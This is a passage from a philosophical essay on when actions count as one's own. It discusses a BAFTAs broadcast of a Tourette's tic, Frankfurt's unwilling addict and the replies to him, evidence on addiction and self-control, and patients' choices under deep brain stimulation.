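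The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, had given MPs more detail in a March letter, quoted in TheWrap's *BBC Director General Explains How 'Sinners' Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast* (2026). He wrote that someone told the editors, who were working in a truck, that there had been a racial slur, but they thought this meant the one they had already removed. Critics had found it suspicious that the BBC cut the words "Free Palestine" from a winner's speech but missed the slur that was broadcast. The BBC replied that it had shortened several speeches to fit three hours into two. The ruling is plausible, though it comes from the BBC's own complaints unit. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) records that the media regulator had received 129 complaints by 2 March, but closed them because viewers had to complain to the BBC first.

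If the ruling is right, neither Davidson nor the BBC intended viewers to hear the slur. But the BBC had far more control over whether they heard it. Its editors had two hours, agreed rules about offensive language and a warning that someone had shouted a slur. They could have asked which award the warning referred to, or listened to the recording again. Davidson had at most a brief urge before he shouted, and no way to take the word back. The editors made an ordinary mistake and could have acted on the reasons they had, so we can blame the BBC for carelessness without accusing anyone there of malice.

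BAFTA was also at fault. In April it published the conclusion of an independent review, which found no malicious intent but criticised the organisation for failing to pass on early warning signs and for having no clear chain of command on the night (BAFTA, 2026). Davidson remembered a microphone just in front of his seat.

The broadcast also wronged him, because it let viewers at home hear a tic that he had expected the BBC to cut. The BBC didn't have his contact details, so it sent him a written apology through a mutual contact. *Tourette's activist at the centre of BAFTA N-word row hits out* (Drayton, 2026) reports that he was unhappy about not receiving it directly.

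## Compulsion: the addict who does not want the drug

A man addicted to heroin phones his dealer, borrows some money, crosses the city and injects the drug. Unlike a tic, this takes an hour of planning, and if the dealer moves the meeting, the man changes his route. Yet he hates his addiction, and as he prepares the syringe he says he doesn't want to be doing this. If we believe him, he is acting intentionally but also, in some sense, against his will.

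### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt used an addict who does not want the drug in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) to explain what makes a desire someone's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to take heroin. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire to want the drug, but he doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. If he wanted that too, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire for a particular first-order desire to move him to act.

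The unwilling addict does want the drug. As Rostbøll points out, he wouldn't be an addict otherwise. But he also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition, meaning that he wants his desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him, because in forming that volition he has identified with his desire to refrain and withdrawn himself from the craving.

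Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving and acts on it just as intentionally, but doesn't care which of his desires moves him. According to course notes from Pomona College, neither man's will is free on this account, because the unwilling addict doesn't have the will he wants and the wanton has no view about which will to have.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Scanlon (2002) notes in *Reasons and Passions* that this man also lacks free will, since he is stuck with his craving and only by coincidence wants to act on it. Frankfurt nevertheless holds him morally responsible for taking the drug, but does not hold the unwilling addict responsible.

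The unwilling addict guides the needle and would correct his aim if his hand slipped, so the injection is his action by Frankfurt's own test of guidance, even though he doesn't endorse the desire behind it. Frankfurt thinks he would have to endorse that desire for it to be his own.

### What makes the second-order desire his?

In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson pointed out that a second-order volition is only another desire. Suppose a woman wants a cigarette and also wants that desire not to lead her to smoke. She picked up the second-order desire from a disapproving aunt and would rather be rid of it. It is hard to see why this desire should be any more her own than her desire for the cigarette.

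If her second-order desire needs a third-order desire to endorse it, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end. But if the second-order desire can be her own without endorsement, we need to know why her desire for the cigarette can't be. Frankfurt gave three answers over about twenty years.

His first answer, in the 1971 paper, was that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Once she has firmly sided with her wish to stop smoking, she has no further question about whether to endorse that choice. This doesn't stop the regress, though it may describe how the commitment feels to her. Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary, since the refusal doesn't explain why the series should end there.

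In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared making this commitment with checking a sum. A man who has added up a column of figures several times could always check again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if he is confident that he would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, someone is wholehearted about a desire if she decides in its favour without reservation and finds no conflict that would make her look further. Any opposing desire that remains in her mind is then an "outlaw", no longer her own.

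This stops the regress in arithmetic because the sum has a correct answer, and checking makes it more likely that we have found it. Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Identification*, doubts that the comparison suits someone torn between two desires, who has to choose one rather than check a result. Deciding may not even remove the conflict, since a man could decide in favour of his work over his family, his family over drinking, and drinking over his work. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt’s concept of identification*, adds that a person can be free of all doubt and still have decided on a whim. If his only reason for siding with a desire is that he felt like it, his lack of conflict doesn't make the decision any less arbitrary.

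Chen therefore proposes that a weaker kind of identification, which comes in degrees and does not require wholeheartedness, is enough to make a desire one's own. This fits the many people who are ambivalent about what they do. But we would still need to explain why forming a half-hearted volition amounts to identifying with it.

Frankfurt's third answer, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), was satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if she has no tendency to change her condition. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is the absence of such a tendency, not another attitude that would itself need endorsement. Michael Bratman objected that someone might lack this tendency because of exhaustion or depression. A man who doesn't mind his drinking only because he has stopped caring about anything hasn't made the desire to drink his own.

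The third answer also makes the second-order desire look unnecessary. If a second-order desire can be mine merely because I am satisfied with it, a first-order desire could be mine in the same way. Frankfurt later came close to accepting this when he wrote that identifying with the contents of one's own mind is "simply the default condition". On that view, owning a desire doesn't require endorsing it. When a thirsty woman drinks a glass of water, her thirst is her own as long as she doesn't reject it. The unwilling addict, however, still disowns his craving.

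### Values and policies

Watson's own proposal, in "Free Agency", was that some desires come from what a person thinks is good, while others have nothing to do with her values. He imagines a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The player doesn't think this would be even slightly worth doing, so he doesn't have to weigh it against the value of good manners. Watson uses "valuational system" for a person's judgments about what is worth doing, and "motivational system" for the desires that move her to act. She acts freely when what moves her is what she values. The unwilling addict is unfree because her desire for the drug moves her to act against her values.

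This has an advantage over Frankfurt's hierarchy. Someone deciding whether to go to a party usually thinks about the party, the cost and the journey home, not about which desires she would like to have. Her judgment that the party is worth the journey is already a view about what to do, so it seems to need no higher-order desire to support it.

But people can also be estranged from their values. A man brought up to think that all pleasure is sinful may go on judging that dancing is wrong while wishing he could stop. We can ask again why his judgment should count as his own. Watson himself later accepted a different problem, that people sometimes commit themselves fully to something they don't think best. A woman who stays up until four playing cards before an important meeting may do so wholeheartedly, although she would admit that sleep would be more worthwhile.

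Bratman looks for an answer in how people organise their lives over time, a view Millgram (2013) describes in detail in *Segmented Agency*. A plan settles what to do, and someone who has adopted one normally carries it out unless she finds a special reason to reconsider. A policy is an open-ended plan for a kind of situation. A self-governing policy settles which of her desires a person will treat as reasons and how much weight she will give them. A department might agree to give great weight to a job applicant's field and none to his present rank. Similarly, a recovering addict might have a policy of giving no weight to how good the drug would feel.

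Bratman thinks that such policies speak for a person because they help to make her the same person over time. In the tradition that goes back to John Locke, a chain of psychological links, such as memories and intentions, connects a woman at forty with herself at twenty. Self-governing policies create many of these links, since she decides things today in light of what she resolved long ago to count as a reason. She must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

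Bratman's account gives a reason for stopping at policies rather than at just any higher-order desire, whereas Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment gave no such reason. But a policy can organize someone's life and still feel like a burden. A man may have a settled policy of giving way to his brother, which has shaped his career and his marriage, and may wish he could be rid of it. Bratman can explain why the policy is a large part of who this man has been, but that falls short of showing that the man endorses it.

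Millgram also worries that a policy someone adopted for convenience may not express what she really thinks. People often adopt policies because their values leave several options open and they have to settle on one. In his example, a university's honour code requires teachers to treat every student as honest. A teacher may follow this rule in everything he does while being quite sure that a particular student has cheated.

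### "It was my resentment speaking"

David Velleman argued in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) that explaining an action by its mental causes can leave out the agent even when nothing goes wrong with those causes. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's casual remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies sharper.

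Unlike Davidson's climber, whose nerves loosened his grip on the rope, the man in the quarrel spoke because of a decision, which his desires had caused in the usual way. Still, he may feel that he neither made the decision nor carried it out, and may say that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Velleman concludes that the ordinary causal story describes what goes on in a person without explaining how the person takes part.

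We usually suppose that a person considers her motives and then backs one of them. Velleman thinks that some mental state must play this role if we are to explain action the way science explains other events, and he proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a woman decides to be patient with her friend, this desire adds its strength to the motive that seems to her to offer the better reason. The man in the quarrel never considered whether he had good reason to end the friendship, so the desire had no part in what he said.

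This is an ingenious answer to the regress. If the woman asks whether to let this desire move her, she is looking for reasons, so the desire is already moving her. She therefore can't step back from it while deliberating, as she can from a craving or a value. But that doesn't show that what the desire does counts as something she does. Millgram, with an apology to Velleman, writes that Velleman's choice of mental state strikes everyone as "wacko". Bratman's policies seem more plausible partly because he doesn't claim that they are impossible to disown.

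Jennifer Hornsby replies in *Agency and Alienation* that Velleman is wrong to look for an agent among the states inside a human being, because the human being is the agent. If a description of events leaves the person out, adding another state to it won't include her. For Hornsby, a woman raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it and it rises because she is exercising her capacity to raise it. Hornsby admits that this is circular as a definition, but she doesn't think we can do better without mentioning the person.

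Hornsby also finds it odd that the causal story should be adequate for addicts and people who are tired or depressed but need an extra ingredient for everyone else. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before catching her bus isn't expressing deep values or deliberating much, but nothing is missing from her agency. Hornsby thinks of alienation as falling short, by degrees, of an ideal agent who has self-control, knows herself and acts wholeheartedly. An addict falls short, but his desires are still his, and he exercises his own capacities when he acts on them. Hornsby reserves talk of alien forces in the brain for cases such as an anarchic hand.

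Hornsby is convincing about the injection, which the addict certainly carries out. Her reply helps less with the quarrel, because it doesn't show how resentment can shape a whole conversation without the man noticing. We might want a psychological explanation of that even if we no longer look for a small agent inside him. On her view, though, a person can act without endorsing what they do, and endorsement is only one of several things that make someone a better example of an agent.

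### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

The addict seems right to condemn what he does, but in Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn condemns something good that he does. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

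Nomi Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for lying to protect Jim. If he had lied only because he was squeamish or afraid of the men, he would have done the right thing by luck. But he has spent weeks talking with Jim about his hopes and fears, and has come to treat him as a fellow human being, although he has never concluded that slavery is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck protects Jim because of Jim's humanity, which is also why betraying him would be wrong. He therefore responds to a good reason even though he doesn't recognise it as one.

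None of the four theories about which motives count as an agent's own easily gives Huck this credit. He has no second-order volition to be moved by his sympathy, and it conflicts with his judgment about what he ought to do. He has no policy of treating Jim's interests as a reason, and he believes the stronger reasons are on the other side. By these tests, his sympathy looks as external to him as the addict's craving.

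Frankfurt has a partial answer because, as Holton explains, by identifying with a desire he means something closer to accepting it than approving of it. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where he is, then tears it up and accepts that he will go to hell. He seems to have sided with a desire he still believes is wicked, so Frankfurt could say the desire is now his own. In the earlier scene with the armed men, Huck does not side with the desire. He works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves in future to do whatever is easiest at the time.

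In a joint article, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggest asking how well the attitude behind an action fits with the rest of the person. Huck's concern for Jim fits with his memories of their conversations, his affection for Jim and his pleasure in Jim's company. An addict's craving may fit badly with nearly everything else he cares about. This fit is a kind of integration, but among a person's attitudes rather than between his brain and muscles. It allows the addict to disown his craving, while Huck's sympathy can count as his own even if he doesn't endorse it.

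Bratman could reply that he was only trying to explain self-government, and that Huck deserves credit but wasn't governing himself. That seems fair. Endorsement may then be necessary for self-government, but Huck's case is a good reason to deny that an agent must endorse an action to deserve credit for it.

### Desires that people reject

Scanlon doubts more generally that rejecting a desire makes it external. Like Hornsby, he thinks it still belongs to the person. He asks us to imagine a teacher whose hated rival has a daughter at the school. The teacher wants to keep the girl out of a leading role in the school play because he can't bear to think how pleased her father would be. He judges that this is no reason to deny her the part, and he treats her fairly. But whenever he thinks of the play, the father's pleasure again seems to him a reason to stop her.

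Scanlon calls this a "seeming", meaning that something looks to a person like a reason. He distinguishes it from an assessment, which is the person's judgment about whether that thing really is a reason. A rational person's seemings would change when her assessments did, but ours often don't. The teacher's spite is therefore the kind of thing his judgment should control, and it reflects something about how he sees other people. Scanlon thinks it matters morally both that the spite keeps coming back and that the teacher rejects it.

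In another of his examples, a husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans, so he has learned to stop and remind himself. His wife may be grateful for the effort and still wish he didn't have to make it. If the thoughtlessness weren't really his, she would have nothing to regret about him.

Frankfurt would reject this account of desire because he thinks of first-order desires as impulses, which move us by their strength and don't in themselves seem like reasons to act. On Scanlon's reading of the unwilling addict, the man keeps seeing the pleasure of the drug and relief from withdrawal as reasons to take it, though he judges that they aren't good enough. On Frankfurt's reading, he sees nothing in favour of taking the drug, and an impulse overpowers him. Scanlon accepts that a case like Frankfurt's is possible but thinks it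 must be unusual.

As Holton mentions, Frankfurt complained that Scanlon makes desire too intellectual. His objection may be right about hunger or an urge to scratch, but most addicts can say what they find attractive about the drug.

Scanlon also distinguishes the question of whether we may judge someone by a desire from the question of whether he can live with it as part of himself. The teacher's endorsement of his spite matters to the second question, and he can reasonably refuse to let the spite have any place in his plans. But he can't escape judgment by withholding his endorsement, so he can't reasonably tell his colleagues that the spite has nothing to do with him.

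### Can the addict resist?

Frankfurt assumed that the unwilling addict can't help taking the drug, and Berofsky, in *Addiction*, holds that addicts lack the power to do otherwise. *Addiction as Powerlessness* describes a difficulty with this view. It seems plausible that an addict suffers from his condition and needs help, and also that he actively keeps it going and is to blame, but the two descriptions seem incompatible. Philosophy Now's *Can Addicts Help It* argues that an insatiable desire needn't be uncontrollable. An alcoholic may never feel that he has had enough to drink and still be able to go without, though it makes him miserable.

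Heyman (2017) proposes to test whether addiction is compulsive by asking whether consequences influence what addicts do. He reports that dependence on illegal drugs typically ends after about four to six years, which would be surprising if addicts had no control. But we can infer little from the typical duration about the people who never stop, and someone who quits in his fifth year may have been unable to quit in his first.

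Trials that offer rewards are a more direct test. In 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people dependent on cocaine the same counselling, but half of them also received vouchers when their urine samples were clean. The vouchers started at $2.50 and rose in value with each consecutive clean sample. Over 24 weeks, the longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the other. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed treatment, compared with 40 per cent in the other.

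Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) tried a cheaper version with 415 users of cocaine and other stimulants at eight ordinary clinics. One group had only the usual treatment. In the other, patients who gave clean samples could also draw for prizes, which cost about $200 per person over twelve weeks. In the prize group, 18.7 per cent stayed off drugs for all twelve weeks, compared with 4.9 per cent in the other group. The share of positive samples was low in both groups, so the prizes may have worked largely by persuading people to keep coming.

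Reviews support the general result. Hypatia Bolívar and colleagues (2021) pooled trials with people taking medication for opioid addiction and found that rewards reduced their stimulant use by a medium to large amount (0.7 of a standard deviation). The effect fades when the rewards stop. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials and found that, typically about six months after the rewards stopped, the odds of being off drugs were only 22 per cent higher for people who had received them.

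These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a craving is irresistible, since some of these people resisted it for the price of a meal. But they don't show that an addict has normal control, because children with Tourette's also tic less when someone rewards them for it, and people who enrol in a trial want to stop, at least to some degree.

The best evidence that addiction impairs control comes from people who have decided to stop and have strong reasons to. John Hughes and colleagues (2004) found that only 3 to 5 per cent of smokers who try to quit without help are still not smoking six to twelve months later. In a study of American doctors whose licences depended on passing drug tests, Thomas McLellan and colleagues (2008) found that 19 per cent of those who had returned to work under supervision tested positive at least once in five years. Most of the doctors stayed clean, which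 shows how much consequences matter, but some used drugs or alcohol again although they knew they could lose their careers.

Laboratory tests mostly support this. In one common test, people press a button as quickly as they can, but must hold back when an occasional signal appears after they have begun to respond. Janette Smith and colleagues (2014) reviewed 97 studies of this and similar tasks. People dependent on cocaine, methamphetamine, tobacco or alcohol were worse at holding back than other people, but the reviewers found no such problem in users of opioids such as heroin. Some of the difference may have existed before the addiction and helped to cause it.

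Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory would explain how someone can crave a drug without approving of it or even enjoying it. They argue that repeated drug use sensitises the brain systems that make things attractive, which differ from the systems that produce pleasure. Rats with more dopamine in part of this circuit work harder for sugar when they notice a signal for it, but show no more signs of liking the taste. In people, the sight of a syringe could then set off strong wanting years after the drug stopped being enjoyable. Nilofar Vafaie and Hedy Kober (2022) reviewed 237 studies and found that stronger cravings and stronger reactions to such cues predicted later drug use. This shows that craving makes a relapse more likely, whereas Frankfurt assumed that the addict could not resist it.

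A man who refuses the drug for a $10 voucher but not for his daughter's sake needn't care more about the voucher. He will get the voucher this afternoon if his test is clean, whereas one more injection will make little visible difference to his daughter. Neil Levy suggests that an addict's judgment also shifts while he is craving. In the morning the man is sure that he wants to stop, but by nine in the evening he has persuaded himself that tonight can be an exception. If so, he endorses taking the drug when he takes it and regrets it the next day. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who rejects his craving even as he gives in to it, may be less common than the man who keeps changing his mind.

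What such a man does in the morning matters. He could give his bank card to his sister, delete the dealer's number or ask a clinic to test him twice a week. If he does these things and relapses anyway, we have good reason to believe that he was fighting the craving, as he says. If he could easily take these precautions and never does, his sister might reasonably begin to doubt it.

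## Choices made under brain stimulation, and whether later endorsement makes them one's own

When an addict talks himself into taking heroin in the evening and regrets it the next morning, we are unsure which attitude to treat as his own. Electrical brain stimulation makes this problem harder because a doctor can change what a patient does, and sometimes what he wants, by adjusting the current.

### Movements that a current produces

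The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on people with epilepsy who stayed awake under local anaesthetic. Before removing any tissue, he touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find out what each part did. When he touched the motor cortex, the patient's hand might move. Penfield often asked patients about the movement, and in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he wrote that they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did."

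José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, described a different reaction in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). One of his patients had electrodes deeper in the brain. Whenever the current came on, he turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side, as if he were looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. The patient took the movement for his own and always had a reason for it. He said he was looking for his slippers, had heard a noise, or felt restless.

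Delgado could not tell whether the patient was making up a reason for a movement that the current had caused. The current might instead have made him seem to hear a noise, which he then turned to investigate, like someone who gets up to answer a doorbell that rang on the radio. His reasons varied while the movement stayed much the same, which suggests but doesn't prove that he was inventing them.

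Some of Michel Desmurget's patients believed they had moved when they hadn't, and others moved without noticing. One patient said he had talked, and asked what he had said, although he had been silent and his muscles had shown no activity.

Penfield's patients were right about who had moved their hands, but they knew that a surgeon was standing over them with an electrode. The current interfered with the processes that people depend on to report whether they turned their heads, so these cases don't show that such reports are usually wrong. But when we have reason to suspect such interference, a patient's sincere report that he acted is weak evidence that he did.

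### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest, which delivers a current day and night. The current can greatly reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and doctors can adjust it or turn it off.

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a 62-year-old man who had had a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease for three years. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When his doctors changed the settings, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. The doctors found no setting in between that kept his mind clear and also controlled his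 physical symptoms.

He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors judged that he was competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they relied on what he said then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, so they arranged his legal commitment.

Leentjens returned to the case in Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. This account adds that the range of tolerable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed, but gives no reason for the patient's choice.

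In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer argued that discussions of brain stimulation neglected alienation and authenticity (roughly, living as one's true self). In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), she suggested that a patient may have to choose between authenticity and autonomy, because stimulation may take away his competence, and with it his autonomy, while making him feel less alienated from himself. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) replies that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. On that view, a patient who gives up either one isn't fully autonomous.

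Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls Kraemer's conclusions somewhat speculative because they rest on one patient's testimony. Most people would give up a great deal to be able to get out of bed, which is enough to explain the man's choice, though he may well also have felt more like himself with the current on.

It isn't obvious that the doctors were right to ask him with the stimulator off. He could weigh the alternatives only then, but he was also at his most disabled and might have agreed to almost anything that would let him move. And he was deciding for a man who would spend his days manic and might see things differently. Still, a person can competently choose to give up competence, as patients do when they agree to a general anaesthetic. Because the effect was largely reversible, his doctors could have turned the stimulator down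 from time to time and asked him again.

The choice would have been harder if he had been competent in both states. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a woman called Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She can have an operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or one that is harder to recover from but might remove it. With the stimulator on, she is in low spirits and doesn't think the second operation is worth it. With it off, she is more confident and wants to try. In both states she can understand, remember and weigh the facts and say what she wants, which is what the law of England and Wales requires for competence.

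Meier and D'Sa propose asking such patients once with the stimulator on and once with it off, and treating matching answers as unaffected by the stimulation. This seems sensible, though a patient could give the same answer for different reasons. Ruth might refuse the harder operation with the stimulator on because she is in low spirits, and with it off because her tremor frightens her. Doctors may also have to wait a few hours for the current's effects to fade, and some changes to the brain, such as scarring around the electrodes, are permanent. If Ruth's answers differ, asking twice has revealed the problem, but her surgeon still doesn't know which answer to act on.

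### Feeling more or less like oneself

Much of the interest in authenticity comes from interviews with patients. Pugh (2020) reports in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some people with Parkinson's disease told Yves Agid and colleagues that they no longer recognised themselves after treatment. Another patient told Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, "I do not feel like myself anymore". Richter quotes two others from Schüpbach's study who said they felt like a robot and like an electric doll. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues heard people speak of becoming a different person.

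Other patients felt the opposite. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, mention people who said the treatment let them live as their true selves by removing an illness that had stood in the way.

We don't know how common either experience is. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who found that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or the self. The eight primary studies that investigated such changes all lacked a control group.

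Even when a patient changes, the current may not be the direct cause. A man who suddenly recovers after fifteen years of illness may feel strange because his marriage and daily routine were built around it. If he feels strange only when the stimulator is on, that doesn't settle the matter, because he is also well only then. Researchers would have to compare him with people who had recovered equally well without stimulation, but there are few of them, since doctors mostly offer the treatment when nothing else has worked. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues think the changes matter morally whatever causes them.

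Pugh also warns against taking talk of a "different person" literally. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which makes someone the same individual over time, from narrative identity, which is roughly the story of who she is. Stimulation is very unlikely to destroy numerical identity, but it may disrupt narrative identity. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that divorce and bereavement do this too. They think we should ask whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

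How a patient feels about the effects of stimulation matters to her welfare, but it doesn't tell us which of her actions are her own. A man who feels like a robot while he makes tea is still the one making it. Someone who finds her new impulsiveness liberating has approved of it, but only after it began to influence her actions, so we need to know whether approval can come too late to make those actions her own.

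### Approving on Monday of what one did on Sunday

On the later-endorsement view, an action is the agent's own if the agent endorses it at the time or later. The view leaves open whether an action can be the agent's own in other ways.

The view that later endorsement makes a choice one's own has some appeal, because people do many things without first asking whether they approve. A woman says good morning to every bus driver because her mother made her do it as a child, and at thirty she notices the habit and is glad to be someone who does this. Another woman studied medicine because her friends did, and ten years later would choose it again for her own reasons. It would be odd to tell either of them that her greeting or her career belongs to her mother or her friends.

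Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that anyone who forms an intention is committed to a future in which she won't look back on carrying it out and ask regretfully what she was thinking. Later approval would then be something we already aim at when we decide. But someone who regrets her decision has only failed to meet this commitment, which is no reason to say the decision wasn't hers. *Interactive Time-Travel* (2015) goes further and argues that what happens between people can sometimes change what one of them intended earlier. She then has the odd experience of having intended something all along without knowing it. A simpler explanation is that she has come to understand her intention better, or has reinterpreted it.

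Suppose Nadia reads a rude message from her manager on Sunday night, loses her temper and resigns by email without stopping to ask whether she wants to. On Monday she feels relieved and tells her husband that resigning was the best thing she has done in years. On Tuesday she looks at the mortgage and says it was her temper that resigned, not her.

On the later-endorsement view, the resignation is Nadia's own because she endorsed it on Monday, whatever she says on Tuesday. This is the right result when someone endorses an action as he performs it. If a man insults his neighbour with full conviction, the insult is still his when he regrets it later. But it is less clear why Nadia's endorsement on one cheerful Monday should outweigh everything she says about the resignation afterwards.

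We also have to decide when the resignation became hers. If it was already hers on Sunday because she was going to endorse it the next day, then even someone who knew everything about Nadia on Sunday night could not have told whether it was hers. If it became hers on Monday, then it gained a new property after it was over. Past events can gain properties in this way, as when an email becomes the last one a person sends from an account because she sends no more. But we usually think that whether an action was someone's own depends on how she came to do it, not on what happened afterward.

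### Four doubts about later endorsement

We could count only Nadia's latest attitude, so that her attitude on Monday doesn't settle the question permanently. Her resignation would then be her own on Monday but not on Tuesday, and might be her own again by the weekend. Or we could count only her final attitude, but then nobody could be sure of the answer while she was alive.

The timing of a judgment can affect it even when nothing else differs. In three studies, Burns, Caruso and Bartels found that people judged the same behaviour to be more intentional if it was still to come than if it had already happened. They didn't ask about endorsement, but people may judge their own past and future actions inconsistently too. Timing matters in another way for patients with a brain stimulator. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues explain that these patients usually decide whether to continue while the current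 is on, whereas people who take pills often decide whether to take the next one when the last has worn off.

An intervention can also produce the approval along with the action. *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (Matheson 2018) gives the example of Larry, who volunteers at a hypnotist's show hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist knows Larry will go to the bank the next day, and gives him a desire to rob it and a further desire to act on that desire. Larry therefore robs the bank and approves of the desire that moves him, but it is hard to believe that his approval makes the robbery any more his own.

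Something similar may happen under brain stimulation. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after treatment and demanded sex from his partner. When the urge passed, he was himself again and had to face being unable to control it. He could still judge his behaviour by his own values and decide whether the treatment was worth it. They worry more about a patient who welcomes such a change, or one whom stimulation has made so apathetic that he wants to continue the treatment because he no longer cares what it does to him. In these patients, the treatment has changed the values they would need to judge it by.

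We can't ignore every approval that a treatment helps to produce, though. If stimulation relieved a woman's depression, it would also be part of why she was glad to be rid of it, and most of us would still believe her.

The reasons people give for approving can also be false. If Delgado's patient made up the story about his slippers, he would have been approving of a search that never took place, since all he did was turn his head. Nadia might tell her friends that she resigned on principle when she was in fact angry. Her approval would then show that she values principled resignations, and she might live up to that in her next job, but we would learn little from it about the email. Matheson notes that, according to studies in social psychology, people are often mistaken about their own motives, so this problem also arises without brain stimulation.

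Finally, Nadia's approval has to be her own. Suppose she was relieved on Monday only because her husband, who had always disliked her manager, kept telling her that she should be. We could ask whether she endorsed her relief on Wednesday, but then we would need to know whether that endorsement was her own. This regress resembles the one that troubled Frankfurt, except that it runs through later days instead of higher orders of desire. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu discuss a similar complaint from Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope. When someone is struggling to work out which of her desires are authentic, it doesn't help to tell her that any desire she endorses after careful reflection will be, because she needs to know whether she can trust the reflection.

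### Calm reflection and long-held values

An obvious repair is to count only endorsements people give when they are calm, sober, well informed and free from pressure. We could then discount both Nadia's relief and her panic, and ask her again in a month. David DeGrazia similarly requires that a person's identification with a project not come mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Nadia's husband might be one such influence.

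Calm is harder to define for someone with a stimulator. Leentjens's patient could think clearly only with the stimulator off, which left him bedridden, while someone with severe anxiety might be calm only with it on. People can also calmly hold values that their doctors regard as symptoms. Some people with anorexia, for example, have valued extreme thinness for years and can explain why.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu propose looking at how an attitude fits with a person's values over time. Following the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, they hold that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. When two desires conflict, the person has to decide which is more valuable in light of her other values and beliefs. Her values can change a great deal, as long as the change makes sense to her given something she already valued. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts persuade Scrooge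 to stop being a miser by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which works only because he already cares about not dying that way. A person can replace any of her values like this, but not all at once, just as a sailor rebuilding a raft at sea has to stand on some planks while he replaces others.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu argue against Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who think we can ask whether someone is expressing her true self now without comparing her with her past. Nyholm and O'Neill point out that someone who has had obsessions and compulsions for most of her life might be truer to herself without them, even though they are a large part of her story. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu can accept this, because a person can have washed her hands compulsively for years and hated it throughout. They add that if we consider only what she values now, we have nothing to check those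 values against.

This gives them an answer to the regress. We can judge whether to trust Nadia's approval by asking whether it fits with what she has cared about for years, so we don't need a further approval to back it up. If she has long wanted to leave and has turned down two promotions, her relief probably reflects something about her. If she loved the job until Sunday, her relief may have more to do with her husband.

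But once we ask this, it no longer matters much when she endorsed the decision. If leaving fitted her values, it already did so on Sunday night, and what she said on Monday was only evidence of that. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu therefore replace the later-endorsement view rather than repair it.

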